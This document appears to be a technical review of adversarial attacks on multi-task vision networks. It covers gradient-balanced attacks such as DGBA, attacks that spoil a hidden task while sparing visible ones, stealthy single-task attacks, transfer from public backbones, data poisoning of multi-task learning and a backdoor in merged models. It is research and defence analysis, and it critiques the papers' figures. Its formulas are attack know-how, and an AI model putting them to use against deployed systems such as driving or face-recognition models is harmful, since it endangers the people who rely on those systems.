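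They also tried reducing each task's gradient to its signs before adding, which gives each task one vote on whether to raise or lower each colour value. No task can dominate, but a task whose loss hardly depends on a value now counts as much as one whose loss depends on it heavily. Two tasks that the value barely affects can therefore outvote the third, even if it affects the third heavily.

### The generator of 2020

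In the earlier *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020), Guo, Xu and colleagues trained a neural network, called a generator, to produce the alterations. A shared encoder processes the image, and a separate decoder for each task turns the result into an alteration scaled to fit the budget. Once trained, the generator needs a single pass per image, whereas PGD has to compute gradients for every new image.

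One test model was a multi-task network for NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depths. With an l∞ budget of 5, the combined generator's alterations cut the segmentation score from 18.63 to 1.29 out of 100 and nearly tripled the depth error, from 0.63 to 1.80. Three separately trained generators did about as well, with 1.34 and 1.85. The combined generator's main advantage was being smaller and faster, with 1.33 million parameters instead of 3.77 million and 126 milliseconds instead of 342 to make the three alterations.

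The method makes three alterations because each one targets a single task. That suits an attacker who can give each of several separate systems its own image, but not one who has to fool all the heads of one model with a single image. Zhang and colleagues also raise this objection.

Guo and colleagues trained the generator on the logarithm of each task's loss, which they found important because it kept tasks with large losses from dominating.

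### Dividing each gradient by its loss

DGBA replaces the total loss with the average relative rise in loss:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) − Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) ] / Lᵢ(x, yᵢ).

For a small alteration, task i's loss rises by about δ · ∇ₓLᵢ. The attacker therefore wants the δ that has the largest product with the sum of all the gradients, each divided by its own loss. Under an l∞ budget, as with FGSM, the best single step uses only the signs of that sum:

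δ = ε · sign( Σᵢ ∇ₓLᵢ(x, yᵢ) / Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) ).

Zhang and colleagues present this as an integer linear programme because every entry of the direction must be −1, 0 or 1. The programme splits into one simple choice per colour value, so taking the sign solves it exactly. To use DGBA with PGD or Auto-PGD, the attacker replaces the single-task gradient with the balanced sum and recalculates that sum at every step.

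Suppose an image has two pixels and the attacker changes each by 0.1. Task A has a loss of 5 and the gradient (10, −1), and task B has a loss of 0.1 and the gradient (0.3, 0.4). The plain sum of the gradients is (10.3, −0.6), so the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second, just as in an attack on A alone. To first order, A's loss rises by 0.1 × (10 + 1) = 1.1, or 22%. B's loss falls by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.01, or 10%, so the joint attack improves task B.

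DGBA divides each task's gradient by its loss before adding them, which gives (2, −0.2) for A and (3, 4) for B. The sum is (5, 3.8), so the attacker raises both pixels. A's loss rises by 0.9, or 18%, and B's by 0.07, or 70%. Compared with adding the undivided gradients, the change in loss is 4 percentage points lower for A and 80 points higher for B. Adding only the signs of the gradients would leave the second pixel unchanged, because its two signs cancel, and would raise A's loss by 20% and B's by 30%.

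Dividing by the loss also removes the units, so it no longer matters whether engineers measure depth in metres or centimetres. The quotient ∇L/L is the gradient of log L, so DGBA in effect maximises the sum of the logarithms of the losses. Guo and colleagues used the same balancing to train their generator, and DGBA applies it to a single alteration for all tasks.

Tasks can still have unequal influence in a "balanced" attack. In the example, task B decides what happens to the second pixel, and the result is the same as if the attacker had targeted B alone. DGBA divides each task's gradient by its current loss, so a task with a small loss gets a large weight, and a task whose loss has grown tenfold gets a tenth of its initial weight. WGD, the weighted attack by Ghamizi and colleagues, does roughly the opposite, and Zhang and colleagues blame this for its weaker results in their comparison.

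They also argue that the linear approximation introduces almost no error, because the neglected second-order term is less than 0.38% of the linear one. That calculation appears to be wrong, because the second-order term involves every pair of colour values, while their bound counts each value only once. The true bound is larger by a factor of up to the number of values in the image. Their results also suggest that the loss is far from linear over the full range of allowed changes. On a fully shared model, DGBA scored 39.40 with single-step FGSM and 88.51 with PGD. PGD's extra steps would not have helped if the loss were linear. The attack still works because PGD recalculates the gradient after each small step.

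### The tests and the measure

Zhang and colleagues tested DGBA on branched models, in which tasks share the early blocks of a five-block backbone and then separate. The models range from fully separate networks to a single backbone shared by all tasks. The researchers trained 25 models on NYUv2 for segmentation, surface normals and depth, and 15 on Tiny-Taskonomy, a smaller version of Taskonomy, for the same tasks plus keypoint and edge detection. Another 20 NYUv2 models used a lighter backbone, MobileNetV2.

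They score each attack by the average relative loss of performance, which they abbreviate as ARP. For each measure of each task, they compute

± (m′ − m) / m × 100%,

where m is the value before the attack and m′ the value after it, with the sign chosen so that a positive number always means worse performance. They average over the measures within a task and then over the tasks. An ARP of 100 means that performance worsened by 100% on average.

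The table gives the results for six of the NYUv2 models, attacked with Auto-PGD at an l∞ budget of 8.

| Shared blocks | Parameters (millions) | Segmentation alone | Depth alone | Sum of losses | DGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.83 | 30.74 | 75.62 | 58.30 | 87.58 |
| Block 1 by all tasks, 2–3 by two | 62.47 | 37.28 | 113.04 | 83.65 | 130.93 |
| Blocks 1–3 by all tasks | 61.13 | 42.09 | 120.39 | 75.42 | 122.50 |
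| Block 1 by all tasks, 2–5 by two | 42.54 | 38.32 | 101.69 | 80.18 | 115.79 |
| Blocks 1–4 by all tasks, 5 by two | 34.39 | 48.40 | 136.53 | 61.73 | 119.81 |
| Blocks 1–5 by all tasks | 21.28 | 56.39 | 133.54 | 67.42 | 108.57 |

DGBA beat the summed attack on all 25 NYUv2 models, by between 23 and 58 points. This is good evidence that an attacker can do more to several tasks together than earlier joint attacks showed, since most of those used the sum. On Tiny-Taskonomy, DGBA won on 13 of the 15 models, by 4 to 13 points on scores above 200. The summed attack did better on the other two, the fully separate model and the fully shared one.

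In the main text, Zhang and colleagues list eight models per dataset and report that DGBA was the strongest attack on seven for NYUv2 and six for Tiny-Taskonomy. DGBA did less well across the full set of 25 NYUv2 models, where it was strongest on 16 with PGD and 15 with Auto-PGD. In every other case, the strongest attack was the one on depth alone.

The paper also tests an attacker who cannot see inside the target model and instead crafts the alterations on the fully shared NYUv2 model, then uses them against seven models with other sharing patterns. With Auto-PGD, DGBA scored between 25 and 44 in this setting, far below the 88 to 123 it reached with white-box access to the same models. The paper reports that DGBA was the strongest attack in 18 of these 21 tests, but in the published figures it is strongest in 14. The count reaches 18 only if the attack on depth is excluded.

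### Why attacking depth alone can score higher

On the fully shared model, an attack that targets only one of the three tasks has an average score of 133.54, while the attack designed to harm all three has an average of 108.57. This gap reflects how the scores are averaged more than how effective the attacks are.

Segmentation has two measures on NYUv2, the overlap score and the share of correctly labelled pixels. Neither can fall by more than 100%, so segmentation can add at most 33.3 points to the three-task average. Depth has five measures, and two of them are errors with no upper limit. An attacker can therefore keep raising the average by increasing the depth errors, even after both segmentation scores have fallen to zero.

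Zhang and colleagues report that when they attacked depth on this model, the other two tasks lost on average 0.15 times as much performance as depth did. If that figure comes from the same runs as the ARP of 133.54, depth worsened by about 308% and the other tasks by about 46%. An attacker who wants to disable the whole system might well prefer more even damage, even with a lower average.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the summed attack fixed task weights and searched for the best combination, with no weight below 0.1. In 43 of 50 searches, the best combination gave depth a weight of 0.8, the most the search allowed, and each of the other tasks 0.1. DGBA still beat the best fixed weights in 49 of the 50 cases. The exception was again the fully shared model, where the weighted sum scored 109.36.

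DGBA's changing weights probably contribute too. DGBA gives depth less weight as the depth loss rises, while each further increase in the depth error still counts in full toward ARP. This seems to matter more often when the tasks share more of the network. With Auto-PGD, the attack on depth beat DGBA on one of the 11 models with more than 60 million parameters, but on 9 of the 14 smaller models, whose tasks share more.

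Changing the measure can change which task appears fragile. For Tiny-Taskonomy, Zhang and colleagues used the task losses, and the segmentation loss has no upper limit. This helps explain why the PGD attack on segmentation alone scored 248 on separate networks there but only 28.18 on NYUv2. The datasets also differ, but an attack that affected only segmentation could not score 248 on NYUv2.

An attack can instead maximize the damage to the task that suffers least, rather than the average damage across tasks. *Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization* (2025) proposes doing this by adjusting the task weights as the attack runs, and reports significantly better worst-case results than existing methods. This seems closer to what "attacking all tasks" should mean, since damage to depth estimation can't make up for leaving segmentation intact.

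### Adversarial training against multi-task attacks

Developers can use the same attacks to train a more robust model. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of the fully shared NYUv2 design on adversarial examples, using a different PGD attack for each. They then tested every version against all five attacks. The table gives the ARP for three of those attacks and the accuracy each version lost on unaltered images.

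| Attack used in training | Accuracy lost on unaltered images (%) | Depth alone | Sum of losses | DGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 105.74 | 58.79 | 88.51 |
| Segmentation alone | 16.53 | 16.70 | 19.41 | 19.92 |
| Surface normals alone | 14.36 | 25.52 | 25.78 | 29.26 |
| Depth alone | 13.75 | 14.12 | 18.48 | 20.31 |
| Sum of losses | 16.07 | 13.16 | 16.03 | 16.62 |
| DGBA | 15.98 | 12.76 | 15.98 | 16.64 |

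Training against an attack on one task also protected the others. Training only on examples aimed at segmentation reduced the depth attack's damage from 105.74 to 16.70. Training against attacks on several tasks at once helped a little more. For this training, examples from DGBA worked about as well as examples from the plain sum, even though DGBA may be the better attack.

DGBA remained the strongest attack on every trained version, beating the next strongest, the summed attack, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The paper's figure of up to 18.65 points is DGBA's lead over the weakest rival, an attack on surface normals.

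The protection would be weaker in use than these figures suggest. ARP compares a model's performance under attack with its performance on unaltered images, which adversarial training had already reduced. In the version trained with DGBA, the segmentation score on unaltered images fell from 25.88 to 15.67. With the drops from training and the attack combined, this version performs roughly a third worse than the original model did without an attack, which is still a large improvement on 88.51.

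All of these attacks used PGD. On the undefended model, switching to Auto-PGD raised DGBA's score from 88.51 to 108.57, so the trained versions may be weaker than the table suggests. Training with FGSM examples, which takes less computation, reduced accuracy on unaltered images by only 3.6% to 5.5% and cut DGBA's score from 39.40 to between 8.83 and 17.09. But the attack in this test also used FGSM, and a model that resists single-step attacks like FGSM can still be vulnerable to PGD.

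### Does sharing parameters weaken a model?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off, because sharing parameters can make a model more accurate on its tasks but also makes it easier to attack. They support this with measurements of attack transfer and of DGBA's total damage, but the two sets of measurements are not very consistent with each other.

The evidence is stronger on transfer, the extent to which an attack on one task also harms the others. Each task was attacked separately, and the damage to each of the other tasks was divided by the damage to the target. A ratio of 0 means the other tasks were unharmed, and 1 means they were damaged as much as the target. For attacks on segmentation, the average ratio was 0.02 when the tasks shared no blocks. It rose to 0.12, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.26 as they shared one to four blocks, and to 0.46 when they shared all five.

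Combining these ratios with the ARP values shows that segmentation, the attacked task, worsened by about 88% in both the fully separate and the fully shared model. The average damage to surface normals and depth rose from about 2% in the separate model to about 40% in the shared one, because the shared backbone passes much of the harm on to the other tasks.

The pattern for the other two targets is less regular. For attacks on surface normals, the ratio rose from 0.17 with nothing shared to 0.53, with a small dip between one and two shared blocks. Some alterations therefore harm even networks that share nothing with the target. For attacks on depth, the ratio was 0.10 with nothing shared, fell to 0.08 with one block and ended at 0.15. The paper reports this as a 1.875-fold increase, measured from the one-block model. Measured from the fully separate model, as for the other two tasks, the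 increase is 1.5-fold. The ratio understates the increase in damage to the other two tasks, which rose from an average of about 19% to about 46%, because depth itself also suffered more in the shared model.

The evidence on total damage is weaker. The paper notes that DGBA's score on NYUv2 rises from 87.58 for the fully separate model to 108.57 for the fully shared one. But the scores in between don't rise steadily. The highest of the 25 scores, 130.93, is for a model with so little sharing that it has 98% of the parameters of the separate networks. Every model with any sharing was damaged more than the separate networks, but additional sharing seems to make no difference. The ten sharing models with more than 60 million parameters averaged 112.4, and the fourteen with fewer averaged 110.3. The apparent jump from no sharing to some sharing also rests on a single baseline, because only one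 model is fully separate.

On Tiny-Taskonomy, the effect is reversed, and sharing appears to protect the model. With Auto-PGD, DGBA scored 270.25 on the separate networks, 192.85 on the fully shared model, and in between on all the others. However, segmentation dominates the average because its loss can rise so far, so the comparison may mostly reflect how robust each model's segmentation happens to be. Sharing can also change the accuracy on unaltered images, which is the baseline from which ARP measures every loss. Neither dataset therefore gives a clean test of whether sharing makes a model weaker against an attack on all tasks.

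Sharing a backbone plausibly matters more for single-task attacks, because an attacker who uses only one task's gradient depends on transfer to harm the other tasks. DGBA uses every task's gradient, so it can harm separate networks directly. The attack on surface normals fits this explanation best. Under Auto-PGD, its total damage rose from 23.52 on the fully separate model to 69.60 on the fully shared one on NYUv2, and from 23.21 to 76.06 on Tiny-Taskonomy. Attacks on segmentation and depth also did more damage to the fully shared model on NYUv2, but slightly less on Tiny-Taskonomy, where the targeted task's own loss makes up most of the score.

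## Attacking a task the attacker cannot see

The attacks described so far use the loss of every task they target, so the attacker needs each target's head and correct answers. In 2024, Zhe and colleagues asked whether an attack could work without either. Their main example is a face-recognition gate at the entrance to a building. Visitors know that the gate identifies them, but it also secretly estimates their age and gender. A visitor might want to spoil those estimates and still get in.

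The "attacker" here may be someone protecting their privacy, and earlier researchers altered photographs of faces for the same reason. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to change portraits so that face recognition still worked but gender classification failed. *FlowSAN* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2019) combined several such networks to fool gender classifiers that had not been used in training, and *PrivacyNet* (2020) extended the approach to age and race.

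These methods require choosing in advance which attribute to hide. The 2017 network, for example, learned from an auxiliary gender classifier. That approach would suit a visitor who suspects that the gate estimates gender, because photographs labelled by gender are easy to find. The attack on hidden tasks is more useful to a visitor who does not know what the gate estimates.

### What the attacker has

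Zhe and colleagues define the attacker's access separately for each part of the model:

- He has white-box access to the backbone.
- He has white-box access to the visible heads or, in a harder version, sees only their outputs.
- He has no access to the hidden head and never sees its outputs.
- He has labelled data for the visible tasks but no labels for the hidden one.

The attacker looks for a change to the input, within the perturbation budget, that makes the hidden head's output wrong and keeps the visible heads' outputs correct. Since the attacker never sees the hidden head's output, they can't check whether the attack worked.

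### Making a copy forget

A neural network often loses one skill when developers continue training it only on others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The attack uses this effect in three steps.

1. The attacker copies the backbone and trains the copy further on the visible tasks only. He keeps the heads fixed, so the copy's features must still work with the original heads.
2. He runs his image x through the copy and records the resulting features, B′(x).
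3. He searches for a small alteration δ that makes the original backbone produce almost the same features:

minimise ‖B(x + δ) − B′(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The extra training preserves the features that the visible heads use, but it does not protect features that only the hidden head uses. If the altered image makes the original backbone produce features like the copy's, the visible heads should still predict correctly, while the hidden head loses the information it used.

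The attacker removes whatever the visible tasks do not need, without specifying the hidden task. If the gate had two hidden tasks, he could therefore not choose to disturb only one. Zhe and colleagues did not test this case, since they hid one task at a time.

The attack is weak when the copy forgets little. In a test on face attributes, the extra training blurred the distinction between smiling and unsmiling faces much more than that between faces with and without lipstick. A likely reason is that some tasks overlap, so a copy that still has to recognise gender will probably keep features that also reveal lipstick. Such overlap could be a serious problem at the gate, because features that identify a person may well reveal age and gender too.

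Zhe and colleagues therefore added a stronger version, the CF delta attack (CF stands for catastrophic forgetting). It takes the change in the features, Δ = B′(x) − B(x), and multiplies it by a factor β:

minimise ‖B(x + δ) − (B(x) + βΔ)‖₂ + γ · L_visible(x + δ).

The last term penalises errors on the visible tasks, with weight γ. Setting β = 1 and γ = 0 gives the plain attack.

Suppose the backbone produces two features, and the hidden head detects a smile whenever the first is positive. The original features are (3, 2) and the copy's are (1, 2.1). The plain attack's target is (1, 2.1), which still counts as a smile. With β = 10 the target becomes (−17, 3), and an alteration that moves the features only part of the way there can reverse the answer. The second feature, which a visible head uses, changes much less.

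The attacker also has to choose β and γ without seeing the hidden output. Zhe and colleagues let the attacker use the strongest settings at which no visible task loses more than 0.1 in accuracy (presumably 10 percentage points).

### Results on faces and clothing

The tests used five yes-or-no attributes from CelebA's celebrity photographs and three attributes from DeepFashion's clothing photographs. The target model had a ResNet-18 backbone, and the l∞ perturbation limit was 8/255.

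Zhe and colleagues compared their attacks with three others that need no access to the hidden task. One pushes the backbone's features as far as possible from their original values. Another, dispersion reduction, makes the features more uniform. The third attacks a visible task and relies on the attack transferring to the hidden one. All three had access to the target's actual backbone.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for linear heads. The attacker has white-box access to the visible heads. The averages for visible tasks without an attack are calculated from the published accuracy for each task.

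| Hidden task | Hidden, no attack | Hidden, best of the three rivals | Hidden, plain CF | Hidden, CF delta | Visible, no attack | Visible, CF delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.66 | 59.27 | 89.16 | 37.44 | 88.63 | 99.76 |
| Wavy hair | 81.20 | 56.45 | 69.28 | 23.73 | 92.74 | 99.80 |
| Lipstick | 93.02 | 48.35 | 88.26 | 38.57 | 89.79 | 99.82 |
| Smiling | 92.11 | 49.18 | 49.17 | 30.59 | 90.02 | 99.82 |
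| Black hair | 88.18 | 66.14 | 88.95 | 41.66 | 91.00 | 99.68 |
| Garment category | 81.83 | 19.60 | 49.20 | 18.88 | 78.29 | 93.15 |
| Sleeve length | 85.70 | 44.30 | 62.90 | 17.70 | 76.36 | 96.00 |
| Neckline | 70.88 | 40.10 | 64.65 | 29.33 | 83.77 | 97.28 |

The plain attack often had little effect, and it made black hair slightly easier to recognise. CF delta (with β = 20 and γ = 1) harmed every hidden task. Zhe and colleagues claim that it does at least 20% more damage than existing attacks. Its lead over the best of the three rivals exceeded 20 percentage points on four of the eight tasks, but was only 0.7 points on garment category.

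The attacks differ more in their effect on the visible tasks. When gender was the hidden task, the two attacks on the backbone's features left average accuracy on the other four attributes at 64% and 60%, while CF delta left it at almost 100%. A gate under either feature attack would probably start misidentifying people, and the operator would notice.

CF delta still worked when the attacker could see only the outputs of the visible heads. Compared with having more access, it did less damage to four of the face attributes (gender accuracy, for example, fell to 49.54% instead of 37.44%) and slightly more to the other four tasks. With non-linear heads, it was less able to spare the visible tasks on DeepFashion. When neckline was the hidden task, the average accuracy of the two visible tasks fell from about 80% to 72%, and two of the three rival attacks harmed neckline more.

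The 99.8% accuracy on visible tasks is suspiciously high, because an attack that merely spared these tasks would leave it near 90%. Zhe and colleagues suggest that the copy improved because it was trained on data that the original was not. But the attacker seems to have used the same 10% of the images to train the copy and to craft the attacks, so the copy had probably memorised the right answers for those images. CF delta's penalty also uses the correct visible labels, which may be realistic, since a visitor to the gate knows who he is. It is unclear how well the attack spares visible tasks on images the copy was not trained on.

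Very low accuracy on a yes-or-no task isn't good for privacy either. With non-linear heads, CF delta cut accuracy on smiling to 11.39%. An operator who knew that someone had altered the images could reverse every answer and be right 88.61% of the time, almost as often as the 92.01% without an attack. A visitor who wants to reveal nothing should aim for answers that are as accurate as guesses, but he can't tune the attack to that level because he can't see the hidden output.

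Zhe and colleagues did not include identification among the visible tasks. They altered digital files, whereas a visitor to a real gate would have to change what the camera sees. They also did not test any defences, and left open whether existing ones would help.

### What if the developer has changed the backbone?

White-box access to the backbone is realistic if the developer uses a public one unchanged. In the experiments, however, Zhe and colleagues gave the attacker the target's own backbone. If training had adapted that backbone to the hidden task, it was no longer the public version. If it had stayed frozen, it had never learned the hidden task specifically, so it is less clear what the copy would forget. The experiments don't compare the two cases or test an attacker who has only the public version of a backbone that the developer has modified.

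Other researchers have studied attacks that carry over from a public model to versions that developers have trained further, or fine-tuned, for their own tasks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial examples transferred better from a model to its fine-tuned versions than between independently trained models. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) covered 352 classifiers built from 21 families of public backbones and included attacks that used only the original backbone. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the same experiments, knowing the backbone's weights helped the attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the target was built.

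The attacker may not need to have the exact backbone or know the task. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports effective attacks across backbones trained on different datasets and by different methods. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) used open models that link images and text to attack systems that caption pictures and answer questions about them, and did substantial damage even though the backbones differed. Developers can make such attacks harder, and *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposes a way to fine-tune a public backbone for this purpose.

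These attacks are designed only to do harm. The hidden-task attack must also avoid harming the visible tasks, which takes more precision, so it may well be more sensitive to changes in the backbone.

Transfer from a public model can also fail, as in experiments with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked both CLIP, as it searched for the right caption, and DenseCLIP, an object detector that other researchers had fine-tuned from CLIP. The two separate models resemble a public backbone and a developer's modified version of it. The budget was 8/255 throughout.

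| Attack | Loss of detection accuracy | Loss of caption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP | 15.8% | 99.8% |
| PGD on the detector | 100% | 9.0% |
| Joint attack on both | 100% | 15.7% |
| Detector first, then CLIP | 78.8% | 99.5% |

Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that adversarial examples made for detailed tasks, such as detection and segmentation, often transfer better than those made for coarser ones. Their PGD results show the opposite for detection, with 9.0% of the damage transferring from the detector to CLIP and 15.8% from CLIP to the detector. They conclude that examples made on the specialised models "fail to generalize to the original CLIP".

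Attacking the models in turn worked better, using 6/255 of the budget on the detector and then 2/255 on CLIP. With the same split in the opposite order, caption accuracy fell by only 14.5%, apparently because the larger alteration overwrote the smaller one. The exact gain is uncertain because one table gives the loss in detection accuracy as 78.8% and another as 89.8% for what seem to be the same settings. The method also requires white-box access to both models, so it would not help an attacker against a hidden task.

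*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) found even less transfer. Images that fooled classifiers had no visible effect on object detectors. The paper attributes this to the detectors cropping and rescaling parts of the image.

### Side effects in a driving model

Transfer is often stronger within one model, where the heads share a backbone. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) attacked a network with one backbone and heads for distance, segmentation, motion and object detection, using 100 images from cameras mounted around a car. The table shows how white-box attacks designed to maximize the error on one task affected every task. Distance error is measured against the model's output for the unaltered image, so it is zero before the attack.

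| Attacked task | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Motion | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Detection | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |

Attacking segmentation harmed detection almost as much as attacking detection directly, but attacking detection barely affected segmentation. Transfer therefore depends on which task is attacked as well as on how much the tasks share. It also depends on the attacker's goal. The loss in segmentation was 14% when Sobh and colleagues tried only to make the distances wrong, and 40% when they tried to make near objects look far away.

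Attacks on other tasks had little effect on motion, but this doesn't show that the task is robust, because the motion head compares two successive frames and Sobh and colleagues altered only one of them.

Attackers without access to the gradients had less control over the side effects. They had to find alterations by trial and error, and the resulting alterations were larger. One such attack, meant to make moving objects look stationary, reduced motion accuracy by 13.9% and detection accuracy by 34.7%.

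Sobh and colleagues also tried blurring the altered images, which cut the loss from the attack on segmentation from 86.8% to 14.2%. But blurring unaltered images reduced detection accuracy by 34.3%, nearly as much as an attack did, so a car that needs both tasks could hardly use this defence. The test also favoured the defence, because the attacker had not planned for the blur.

### Sparing the other tasks on purpose

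Side effects can give an attacker away. If a car's segmentation, distances and detections all fail together, the fault is easier to spot than if pedestrians disappear from the segmentation map and everything else looks normal. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* describes how an attacker with full access to the model can avoid such side effects. He maximises the loss of the target task t under a condition for every other task:

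maximise L_t(x + δ, y_t) subject to Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) ≤ Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) for all i ≠ t.

This is hard to solve directly, so the attack uses a weighted sum of the losses in which the target has a positive weight and the other tasks have negative ones. At each step, the attack adjusts the weight of every other task:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − λᵢ · [ Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) − Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) ].

If the attack has made task i worse, the task's weight becomes more negative and the next step does more to repair the damage. The step size λᵢ shrinks whenever the task is no worse than before the attack, which keeps the weights from swinging back and forth. These adjustments add almost no computation to PGD.

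The table shows results for PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 on the indoor photographs of NYUv2. Higher is better for segmentation, and lower is better for the two errors.

| Target | Attack | Segmentation score | Depth error | Surface-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Segmentation | Ordinary | 10.11 | 78.36 | 36.23 |
| Segmentation | Stealthy | 12.32 | 39.56 | 23.21 |
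| Depth | Ordinary | 14.58 | 240.52 | 41.16 |
| Depth | Stealthy | 52.83 | 225.11 | 22.36 |
| Surface normals | Ordinary | 18.91 | 93.36 | 68.05 |
| Surface normals | Stealthy | 46.93 | 38.03 | 63.29 |

The stealthy attack did nearly as much damage to its target as the ordinary attack and, on average, none to the other tasks. Harm can spread between tasks through a shared backbone, and tends to spread further when they share more, but an attacker can evidently avoid this. On Cityscapes street scenes, the stealthy attack harmed its target more than the ordinary one did. Adding a condition cannot raise the highest loss an attack can achieve, so the ordinary attack there was probably weaker than it could have been.

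Some of the spared tasks improved, as they did in the hidden-task experiments. The reason is clearer here, since the negative weights push those tasks' outputs towards the correct answers. The attacker needs the correct answers for every task, and these are much harder to get on the road than from a labelled dataset. The attacker could perhaps use the model's own outputs for the unaltered image instead, which would keep the spared outputs looking the same.

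Adversarial training reduced the damage, but the attack remained selective. At 8/255, the stealthy attack on depth raised the error to 73.72, compared with 225.11 on the undefended model, and the other tasks still scored at least as well as they did on the undefended model without an attack. However, the tables for the adversarially trained models repeat the undefended model's scores on unaltered images. Adversarial training usually lowers those scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining damage to the target came from the attack and how much from the training.

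## Poisoned data and backdoors that pass from one task to another

Every attack described so far alters the input of a finished model, but an attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from or supply part of the model. Zhao, An and colleagues (2018) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning* that false data for some tasks can make a model worse at other tasks whose data is intact. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), a different group from the designers of DGBA, showed in *BadMerging* that one contributor to a shared model can plant a backdoor in a task that someone else contributed.

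### Learning how tasks are related

Zhao and colleagues present their work as the first study of the vulnerability of multi-task learning. It appeared a year before Rezaei and Liu wrote that nobody had studied the subject. The models are simpler than the networks in the previous sections and have no common backbone. Each task i has its own list of weights wᵢ, and its prediction for an input x is the weighted sum wᵢ·x. The only connection between the tasks is a matrix Ω, which records for each pair of tasks whether they are positively related, negatively related or unrelated. Training learns Ω together with the weights:

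minimise Σᵢ (average loss of task i) + (λ₁/2) tr(WWᵀ) + (λ₂/2) tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ)

subject to Ω ⪰ 0 and tr(Ω) = 1.

Each column of W holds one task's weights, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term keeps the weights small. The third penalizes large differences between the weights of tasks that are closely related according to Ω. The constraints keep Ω a valid covariance matrix of limited size.

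For two tasks with one weight each, variances of 0.5 in Ω and a correlation of 0.8, the penalty tr(WΩ⁻¹Wᵀ) is about 2.2 if both weights are 1, and nine times as large, 20, if one is 1 and the other −1. With a correlation of 0, the penalty is 4 in both cases.

This helps a task that has little data. One of the datasets in the study comes from 29 minefields with only about 100 examples each, too few to determine a field's weights reliably, so it makes sense to borrow from similar fields. But a task that borrows from its neighbours also borrows their errors. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula that shows how much:

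wₚ = Σᵢ Φᵢₚ sᵢ, with Φ = Ω(λ₁Ω + λ₂I)⁻¹.

Here sᵢ is a weighted sum of all of task i's training points, including any that an attacker has added. The weights of task p are a mixture of the data from every task, and Φᵢₚ sets the share that comes from task i. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues used in their convergence tests, and the two tasks from the example, a point added to one task shifts the other task's weights 68% as much as it shifts its own task's weights. The figure is 14% at a correlation of 0.2 and zero at a correlation of 0. These figures hold Ω and the point's own coefficient fixed. The same entry of Φ multiplies honest and false points, so a developer who shrinks it to reduce the damage also loses some of the benefit.

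Adding clean data for the target task doesn't necessarily help either. The objective averages each task's loss over its examples, so the penalty has the same weight whether a task has 100 examples or 10,000, unless the developer also lowers λ₂.

### Choosing the false data

Zhao and colleagues divide attacks into three types, according to which tasks the attacker can add data to. In a direct attack, the attacker adds data to the target tasks, for example by posting fake reviews of the products whose ratings he wants to distort. In an indirect attack, he can only add data to other tasks. For example, if a recommendation service treats each user as a task, an outsider can't edit a victim's history but can open fake accounts that the service will learn to relate to the victim's. In a hybrid attack, the attacker adds data to both the target tasks and other tasks.

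The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise, over the added data, the loss of the target tasks on their clean data,

where W and Ω are the result of training on the clean and added data together.

The outer problem is the attacker's, and the inner one is the developer's. They are hard to solve together because every change to the added data changes the trained model. PATOM, the algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, starts with random points and trains the model. It then estimates how each added point affects the target tasks' loss, moves the points in the direction that raises that loss, and trains again. The labels stay fixed, and the points have to stay on the same scale as the clean data.

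PATOM holds Ω constant when it estimates the effect of a point, although Ω changes at each retraining. It therefore does not search for points that would make the attacking tasks seem more closely related to the targets. It also finds only a local optimum, so the worst possible attack may do more damage than the reported ones.

The experiments used three datasets.

| Dataset | Tasks | Input | Measure |
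|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcos | 7: the torque at each joint of a robot arm | 21 positions, velocities and accelerations | normalised mean squared error |
| Landmine | 29: mine or not, one task per minefield | 9 features from radar images | area under the ROC curve |
| MNIST | 10: one yes-or-no task per handwritten digit | 128 features from each image | area under the ROC curve |

For the convergence tests, Zhao and colleagues chose three target tasks on Sarcos and 15 on Landmine. The indirect attacker could add data only to the other four Sarcos tasks and the other 14 Landmine tasks. The added data equaled 20% of the clean data in each attacked task. On both datasets, all three kinds of attack converged in fewer than ten rounds. They report that PATOM's attacks did significantly more damage than the baselines, and that an attacker could significantly degrade the target tasks either directly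 or through related tasks.

This shows that an indirect attack can work, but under conditions that favor the attacker. He knows the whole model and contributes a sixth of the data in every task he can reach. On Sarcos, the indirect attacker added 240 points in total and the direct attacker only 180, so the indirect attack would be less efficient even if it did equal damage. The models are also linear, so the results are weak evidence of how much poisoned data for one task would harm another in a deep network with a shared backbone.

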